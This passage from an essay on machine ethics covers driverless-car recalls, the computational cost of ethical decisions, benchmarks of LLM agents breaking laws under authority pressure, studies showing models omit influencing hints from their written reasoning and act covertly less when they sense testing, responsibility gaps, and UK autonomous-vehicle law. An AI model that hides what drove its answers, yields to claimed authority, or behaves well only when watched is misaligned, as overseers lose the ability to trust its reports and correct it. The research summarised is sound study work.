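The same problem affects the latest figures. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began to review whether the update had been adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened afterwards. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no school-bus citations since March. Most of the incidents could have happened after the update even if it had helped, since the period before it was short. The lack of citations shows only that no officer or camera system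 issued one, over months that included the summer holidays.

### Situations the software was not ready for

Other recalls concern situations that Waymo's software handled badly or not at all. NHTSA reported in 2026 that the cars might slow down for standing water on a fast road and then drive into it. Another NHTSA notice warned that they might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. On 30 November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles. The cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police officers gave hand signals.

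A police officer's signal overrides the ordinary traffic rules, so drivers must obey it even at a green light. Programmers can easily write this exception into a car's software, but the software must still recognise that the person waving in the road is an officer and work out what the gesture means.

Waymo restricted where and in what weather its cars could drive while it worked on permanent fixes for the water and the construction zones. This was sensible, because a car that stays off motorways needs no rule for motorway construction zones. But a company can restrict its cars this way only once it knows about a gap in their rules, and it may not learn of the gap until a car has driven into the water.

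### How long does a moral decision take to compute?

A machine with the right norm and facts can also fail because it has too little time to decide. Winfield and colleagues' robot had half a second for each decision. Its simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds, or ten seconds for each of 30 moves. If the robot had also considered 30 second moves after each first move, it would have had 900 plans to simulate in the same half second, even though the arena held only two people and a hole.

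*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) analyzes such problems mathematically and finds that consequentialism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics all require computations that quickly become unmanageable. Suppose a care robot must visit 15 patients in the order that causes the least total suffering from waiting. There are about 1.3 trillion possible orders, and checking them all at a million a second would take 15 days. A more efficient method needs only a few million steps, which take several seconds at the same speed, but for 40 patients it would take more than fifty years.

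Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, which means that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. How firmly they can say that a moral problem is intractable depends on what they have assumed:

- Many problems, including the robot's visiting order, are NP-hard. So is finding the likeliest explanation of uncertain evidence, as Shimony proved in 1994. They have no polynomial-time solution unless P = NP, which almost nobody expects but nobody has disproved.
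- Sistla and Clarke showed in the 1980s that checking whether a set of rules in temporal logic is consistent is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This could remain intractable even if P = NP.
- Some planning problems are intractable without any unproved assumption. Nallur cites work by Mundhenk and colleagues (2000) on agents that can observe only part of their surroundings. They proved that, in some versions of the problem, no method finds the best plan in polynomial time.

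Even if P and NP differ, an NP-hard problem may not need exponential time, in which each added patient would multiply the work by about the same factor. But an algorithm that takes less than exponential time can still be far too slow. If the number of steps grew as 2 to the power of √*n*, a problem of size 100 would take about a thousand steps, but one of size 10,000 would take more than 10³⁰.

These results are about finding the exact best answer in the hardest cases. A nurse doesn't compare a trillion routes before starting her round, and a robot that visited the most urgent patient first would usually do well enough. The amount of computation required is therefore a weak argument against ethical machines in general, but a better one against expecting a machine to maximise anything over a long future. It also explains why designers fall back on short rules that are sometimes wrong.

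### When the task wins

An agent built on a language model can often state a legal rule correctly when asked. Three benchmarks test what such agents do when they have a task to finish.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models harmless-sounding requests from organisations in the European Union. The requests covered six areas, including data protection, discrimination and consumer protection, and an agent could fulfil each one lawfully or unlawfully. Qwen3 14B acted lawfully in 38.1% of the runs that counted, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model, did so in 55.3%. Larger models were not reliably better. When the researchers added the relevant legislation to Gemini's instructions and told it to comply, its score hardly changed.

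The test has some weaknesses. The 600 requests are rewordings of only 60, and the researchers recorded only the agent's first response. They also discarded runs in which it did not use the necessary tool, which left only about 30% of the runs in the worst category. The ranking of the models is therefore uncertain, but none came close to obeying the law consistently.

Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026), in *Copyright-Bench*, tested 11 models on a simpler matter. Agents had to choose a picture for a web page, a piece of merchandise or a presentation to investors. Half of the 200 pictures were free to use, and the other half were copyrighted. The two halves looked alike, but an agent could check the copyright notice stored with each file. The researchers also gave the tasks to 176 people. The table shows how often each group chose a copyrighted picture, with the range across models and tasks:

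| Who chose | No mention of copyright | Told to respect copyright | Told not to worry about licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33–40% | 0–7% | 46–50% |
| Closed models | 38–44% | 10–18% | 20–38% |
| Open-weight models | 45–50% | 18–25% | 52–67% |

Without a reminder, the open-weight models did hardly better than random choice, which would break the rule about half the time. People weren't much more careful, but they responded far better to a reminder. Oddly, the closed models broke the rule less often when the customer told them not to worry about licences than when the customer didn't mention them. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of copyright may make these models more likely to follow the rule.

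In about 45% of 100 violations examined, the agent never opened the copyright notice. In about 25%, it read the notice and used the picture anyway, for example because it assumed the customer had already bought the rights or lost track after checking many other files. In only about 10% did the agent recognise the legal risk and put the customer's wishes first. Most of these failures therefore look more like carelessness than defiance. The benchmark covers only one kind of infringement under American law, and carelessness may matter less where breaking the law takes a deliberate step, such as guessing a password.

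Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, tested whether agents keep following rules under pressure. Their benchmark, MAC-Bench, turns 847 rules from privacy laws, security standards and similar sources into 4,128 scenarios. For example, a manager might demand a salary report immediately when the quickest way to produce it is to export the whole staff database. Without pressure, the six models they examined most closely scored between 94% and 99% on a compliance measure that gives serious violations more weight. When somebody claimed high authority, GPT-5's score fell from 99.1% to 40.2%.

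In the main test, 12 models worked in teams of agents under a combination of authority and urgency. The teams completed between 82% and 98% of their tasks, but their compliance scores ranged from 18% to 52%. How the agents were organised made a large difference. GPT-4o's compliance score was 72.1% as a single agent and 38.5% in a team with a hierarchy, although the team finished more tasks. Zhao and colleagues think responsibility became diffuse because each agent attended to its own part of the job rather than to the rules as a whole. The exact percentages may not carry over to real offices, because language models wrote the scenarios and built the simulated offices.

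The newest models in these three benchmarks are about a year old, so the rates may not hold for current ones. An agent might also behave better in a test than in real use, which is what Hernandez Delgado meant by performative compliance.

### From example scenarios to benchmarks

Figures like these were unavailable for most of the field's history. Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed 48 ethical machines in 2020 and found that more than half had not been evaluated at all or had been evaluated only informally, for example with a few scenarios in which the machine did what its makers expected. About half of the rest had been tested, and the other half had formal proofs. Few researchers published their code, so others could seldom repeat the work. In 2019, Winfield, Michael and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in simple laboratory settings.

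The main obstacle was the lack of agreed correct answers to test machines against. Tolmeijer and colleagues list three possible sources, none of them ideal. The public may share a prejudice, experts disagree, and the law leaves out much of everyday morality. For example, the law doesn't forbid most lies, but few people would want a care robot that regularly lied to them. The survey also found no benchmarks for comparing machines and recommended building them for particular fields, using cases on which specialists agree.

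The newer benchmarks meet part of this request. They score answers against the law, run the same tasks on many models and, in the copyright study, compare the models with people. Lichkovski and colleagues keep part of their test private so that developers can't train models on it. Regulators' records of driverless cars add evidence from real streets. In 2020, no survey could have included evidence from real use for most ethical machines.

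Care robots have benefited much less. The enforcer for the rehabilitation robot passed all its simulated cases, but the right answers were taken from its own rules. A benchmark based on law could test whether a robot respects a competent patient's refusal, but not whether it asks again kindly. A useful test would need to use cases on which experienced nurses agree, and require the robot to recognise confusion from a patient's face and voice rather than from a written description.

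### What handwritten and learned norms fail at

In the copyright test, a few lines of ordinary code could have prevented the violations. Every copyrighted picture had a notice in its file, so a handwritten filter could have checked for one before accepting the agent's choice. The filter would have worked regardless of how urgent the job was or what the customer thought about licences. Learned norms are weakest at this kind of consistency. A language model may follow the rule in one conversation and break it in another because someone has worded the request differently or claimed to be the chief executive.

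Handwritten norms fail when no rule covers the situation or when the program gets the facts wrong. If a copyrighted picture had no notice, the filter would have to let it through or reject every picture without one, including those free to use. A learned system might do better by recognising a photographer's style or searching for the original. There is little evidence for this so far. When Hui and colleagues removed the notices, many of the agents broke the rule substantially more often.

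A handwritten check around a learned system is therefore a good idea wherever the norm depends on a fact that software can detect reliably. The check can fail if the detection is wrong. A strict rule against moving while a school bus has its signals on would not have stopped the car in Austin if the program had accepted the remote worker's "No" as fact.

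## Can outsiders tell why a machine decided as it did, and who answers for it?

Investigators could partly explain why the Waymo car in Austin drove past the school bus, because they had a record of the question it sent to the remote worker and the answer it received. Someone watching from the pavement would have seen only that the car didn't stay stopped. Courts often need to know why something happened as well as what happened. When a driver runs over a neighbour, what looks like the same collision may be murder if he meant to kill her, a lesser offence if he was looking at his phone, or no crime if she stepped out from behind a van.

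Two machines can do the same thing for different reasons. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe two cars that each hit a dog rather than a person, but only one of them had killing dogs as a goal. A court that attributed whatever intention best explained the behaviour couldn't tell the cars apart, because both intentions explain it equally well. Investigators would have to find out what each car does when there is a dog in the road and no person to save, or inspect its program.

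### What a court can learn from a rule-based machine

A program whose rules were written by people can leave good evidence of why it acted as it did. Suppose a care robot has a rule about falls but doesn't call for help when a woman falls, and she dies. A court could obtain the rules, the sensor readings and a log of what the robot did. The log might show that the robot classified her as responsive, not confused and refusing help, so no rule required it to call.

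An expert could then rerun the program with the same readings and should get the same result. The expert could also change one reading at a time. If the robot calls for help when the readings show that she is confused, its mistake about her confusion explains why it failed to call. A court can't test a nurse's decision this way, because the nurse can't relive the evening with one fact changed.

But if the robot uses a neural network to detect confusion, the log will show that the network's output was "not confused" but not how the network produced it. The log also will not show why the designers gave refusals so much weight. They may have consulted nurses, or a manager may have wanted fewer expensive call-outs. To find out, a court would have to read the company's emails and question the people who wrote them.

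### Can a language model explain itself?

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. This seems to make agents built on them easier to question, but the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so a faithful explanation would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the hint was information the model had supposedly obtained through unauthorised access, R1 acknowledged using it only 19% of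 the time. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity doesn't account for the omissions.

Both models are now old, and written reasoning can still be informative. Later in 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment with hints that a model could use only by working through several steps. The written reasoning then nearly always revealed the hint. A model apparently needs to write out its steps to solve a complicated problem, but a simple hint can influence its answer without appearing in the text.

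So a court could trust some explanations more than others. An agent that spent an hour breaking into a competitor's computer would probably include the plan in its written reasoning, but one that rejected a job applicant because of her name might write down only respectable reasons. The record of what an agent did is usually better evidence than its explanation. In the copyright test, for example, Hui and colleagues could tell from the record which agents had opened the copyright notice. Such a record can show that an agent had the information, but not why it went ahead anyway.

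### Models that recognise a test

A court could also rerun a language model in the same situation. The model's behaviour may vary between runs, so the court would learn how often it acts as it did, rather than why it did so originally. The model may also detect that somebody is testing it.

Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Schoen and colleagues, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of such actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they also found that models acted covertly less often when they believed they were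 being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

Reconstructing an agent's decision in court is also a test, and it might make the agent look more law-abiding than it was. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, criticises researchers more generally for judging whether AI is responsible or ethical mostly by its behaviour. He thinks trustworthy agency also requires intentional action and an ability to understand the norms that apply. He may be right, but there is no agreed test for these, so courts will have to rely on records and behaviour for now.

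### Do people judge machines as they judge each other?

Jurors may not treat a machine's act like a person's, even when the evidence is the same. Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, randomly assigned 5,904 people in the United States to read about either a person or a machine doing the same thing. In many of the scenarios, participants rated how harmful, intentional and wrong the act was. The researchers then fitted a formula to the ratings:

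wrongness = *a* × harm + *b* × intention + *c* × harm × intention + a constant for each participant

Harm and intention run from 0 to 1. Wrongness runs from 0 (extremely right) to 1 (extremely wrong).

| Who acted | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine | 0.345 | −0.168 | 0.303 |
| A person | 0.182 | −0.163 | 0.513 |

When an act is completely unintended, going from no harm to the greatest harm increases its judged wrongness nearly twice as much for a machine as for a person. For the most harmful act, going from no intention to full intention adds 0.135 to the wrongness for a machine and 0.350 for a person. Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. They call this a simplification, since intention also affected how people judged machines.

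When a falling tree or a person jumping into the road caused a car crash, participants judged a machine driver more harshly than a human one and thought the outcome was more intentional. They seem to have treated the crash as bad luck if a human was driving and as an error if a machine was. In cases of unfair hiring or school admissions, they judged people more harshly than machines.

The formula is rough. Ratings of harm and intention depended on whether the agent was a machine, and Hidalgo and colleagues admit that their model makes a "heroic assumption" in ignoring this. The participants were also judging short stories, not deciding what a company should pay. Still, a jury might well blame a manufacturer for a crash that it would forgive a driver. This is partly reasonable, because the designers had months to prepare for a falling tree and the driver had a second to react. But blaming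 the manufacturer would be unfair if no car could have stopped in time.

### Acting for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) that an autonomous weapon's reasons would be deficient even if a court could read them perfectly. They imagine a racist who joins an army in a just war because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity. He obeys every rule and kills only legitimate targets, but there is still something wrong with how he acts. A machine has no hatred, but in their view it can't act for good reasons either, because it lacks the mental states that acting for a reason requires. It would resemble a sociopath who follows the rules and is unmoved by the people he kills.

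The obvious reply is that correct conduct is what matters to the people affected. A woman who refuses a vitamin wants her care robot to stop pressing her, and a pedestrian wants the car to brake. Neither gains much if the machine also has the right motive. Most pedestrians would surely choose a reliable machine over a less reliable human driver who brakes out of concern for them.

This reply is convincing for braking, but less so when someone also wants the right motive. A lonely patient may value a visit because the visitor cares about her, and a robot that only seems to care can't give her such a visit. Knowing an agent's reasons also helps predict its conduct. A nurse who respects refusals only when her supervisor is watching will behave differently when left alone, and an agent that obeys the law only during tests will behave differently once it is in use. A hospital therefore has good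 reason to find out what produces a robot's behaviour, whether or not the robot can have reasons in the sense Purves and colleagues require.

People also have reasons for designing and using the machine. If designers limit a robot's reminders because they respect its patients' choices, the right reasons influence what the robot does, although they are the designers' reasons. This is less true of norms the machine has learned, since perhaps nobody chose the resulting behaviour.

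### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a related problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. The makers and operators of a machine that keeps learning may be unable to do either, and the machine itself can't be responsible. It may therefore cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

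Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies this to war, using the example of an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose the wrong targets, and they can't control what it learns. The commander didn't choose this target. Punishing the weapon makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for deaths like these, so armies shouldn't use such weapons.

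One answer is to hold makers and operators liable anyway. The law can make a company pay for the harm its product causes even if nobody proves carelessness, which gives it a reason to make the product safer. Matthias's condition also seems too strict, even for blame. A company that knows its robot sometimes mistakes confusion for a considered refusal can't predict which patient will die, but it can estimate the risk and decide whether to sell the robot. If it took every reasonable precaution, perhaps nobody is to blame, as when a patient dies despite good treatment. The gap then remains only where a machine does something that would be a terrible crime if a person did it, although everyone involved was careful.

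Proponents of law-following AI suggest imposing duties on the agent itself. A court could then find that the agent had broken the law, but this wouldn't identify anyone to blame. In the University of Bern's *Who is responsible when an AI drone crashes?* (2026), the philosopher Vera Hoffmann-Kolss says that autonomy isn't enough for responsibility. A system would also have to be aware of the good and bad consequences of its actions and make independent decisions, and she doesn't believe that current systems do.

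The remaining answer, from Sparrow, is to not delegate some decisions to machines. Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, thinks nobody has closed the gap in a way that takes moral responsibility seriously. She criticises researchers for concentrating on whether weapons comply with the law, because a lawful act can still be unethical. For her, responsibility means answering to the people affected and treating them as human beings rather than data points.

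This is a strong argument for keeping decisions to kill with people. It doesn't apply to emergency braking, where there is no time to ask anyone and refusing to delegate would mean more deaths. Putting a person in charge on paper can also be unfair to them. A remote worker who has a few seconds to respond to a prompt from a car may take the blame for a system that somebody else designed badly. But Hidalgo and colleagues found that their participants tended to hold people higher up the chain of command responsible when an organisation delegated work to AI.

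### Britain's answer for cars

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* assigns responsibility in advance. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", such as its manufacturer, with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle safe and legal. If nobody in the vehicle is in a position to drive, a licensed operator must also detect and deal with problems during the journey. The person in the driver's seat while the car drives itself is the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence through the way the car drives.

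| What happens | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The car speeds while driving itself | The self-driving entity, which may face a penalty or lose its authorisation |
| The user-in-charge is drunk | The user, because the immunity doesn't cover the driver's condition |
| The user ignores a demand to take over, and the time allowed runs out | The user, unless the car failed to deal safely with the lack of response |
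| The user walks away from an illegally parked car | The user |

Compensation for victims is a separate matter. According to the law firm Shoosmiths, an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, gave insurers the role of compensating people injured in accidents involving automated vehicles.

The 2024 Act avoids the question of a machine's intentions. A vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence by a human driver, assuming that nothing can be proved about the driver's state of mind. A car can therefore commit the equivalent of speeding or careless driving, which don't depend on what the driver intended, but not of murder, which does. If engineers deliberately programmed a car to kill someone, a court would look at the engineers' intentions. The assumption might also rule out defences that depend on a driver's beliefs, for example that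 she was speeding to escape an attacker.

A user who claims immunity in a criminal trial must prove that he was the user-in-charge at the time. He therefore most needs a record that the system was switched on, which is much easier to establish than why it made a particular turn. After an incident, government inspectors may investigate the cause, but they may not express an opinion on blame or liability. This restriction is sensible, because engineers have less reason to hide a mistake if they don't fear that the inspectors will blame them.

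### Careful and competent

Under the Act, the government must write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The UK government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (June 2026) sets out ten draft principles and explains that this standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are tired, distracted or drunk. The draft defines careful and competent driving by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic law and adapting to the weather. Cars must also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users, which would help the cyclists who are put at greater risk when a car simply minimises deaths.

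The UK government rejected a numerical target, partly because small trials can't produce enough data. If careful drivers had one serious crash every ten million miles, a fleet of 15 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take more than 13 years to cover that distance. The consultation cites research by Waymo, which reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in America. But in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee is unconvinced that such results will carry over to London's more complex roads.

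The government also left explainability out of the principles, saying other parts of the regulations could deal with it better. A car could therefore meet the safety principles without anyone being able to explain its decisions. That is defensible for ordinary driving, where results are a good guide to safety, but less so after a rare fatal crash, when inspectors need to know whether the same thing could happen again.

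### How much of the Act is in force?

As of 12 June 2026, most of these provisions had not come into force, including the Act's rules on authorising vehicles, the immunity for users and the powers of inspectors. The Secretary of State can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve the safety principles. A few provisions already apply. For example, since January 2026 the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered its self-driving software. The UK government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* aims to put the whole Act into effect in 2027.

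The Act's rules on permits for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026 and allow trials without a driver. However, The Next Web's *Britain built a legal route to driverless taxis in May* (2026) reports that by early September no operator in London had completed even the first stage of getting a permit. When Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers there on 3 September, they used ordinary private-hire licences, which require a licensed driver in the driver's seat. That driver stays legally responsible for the car even while the software is driving.
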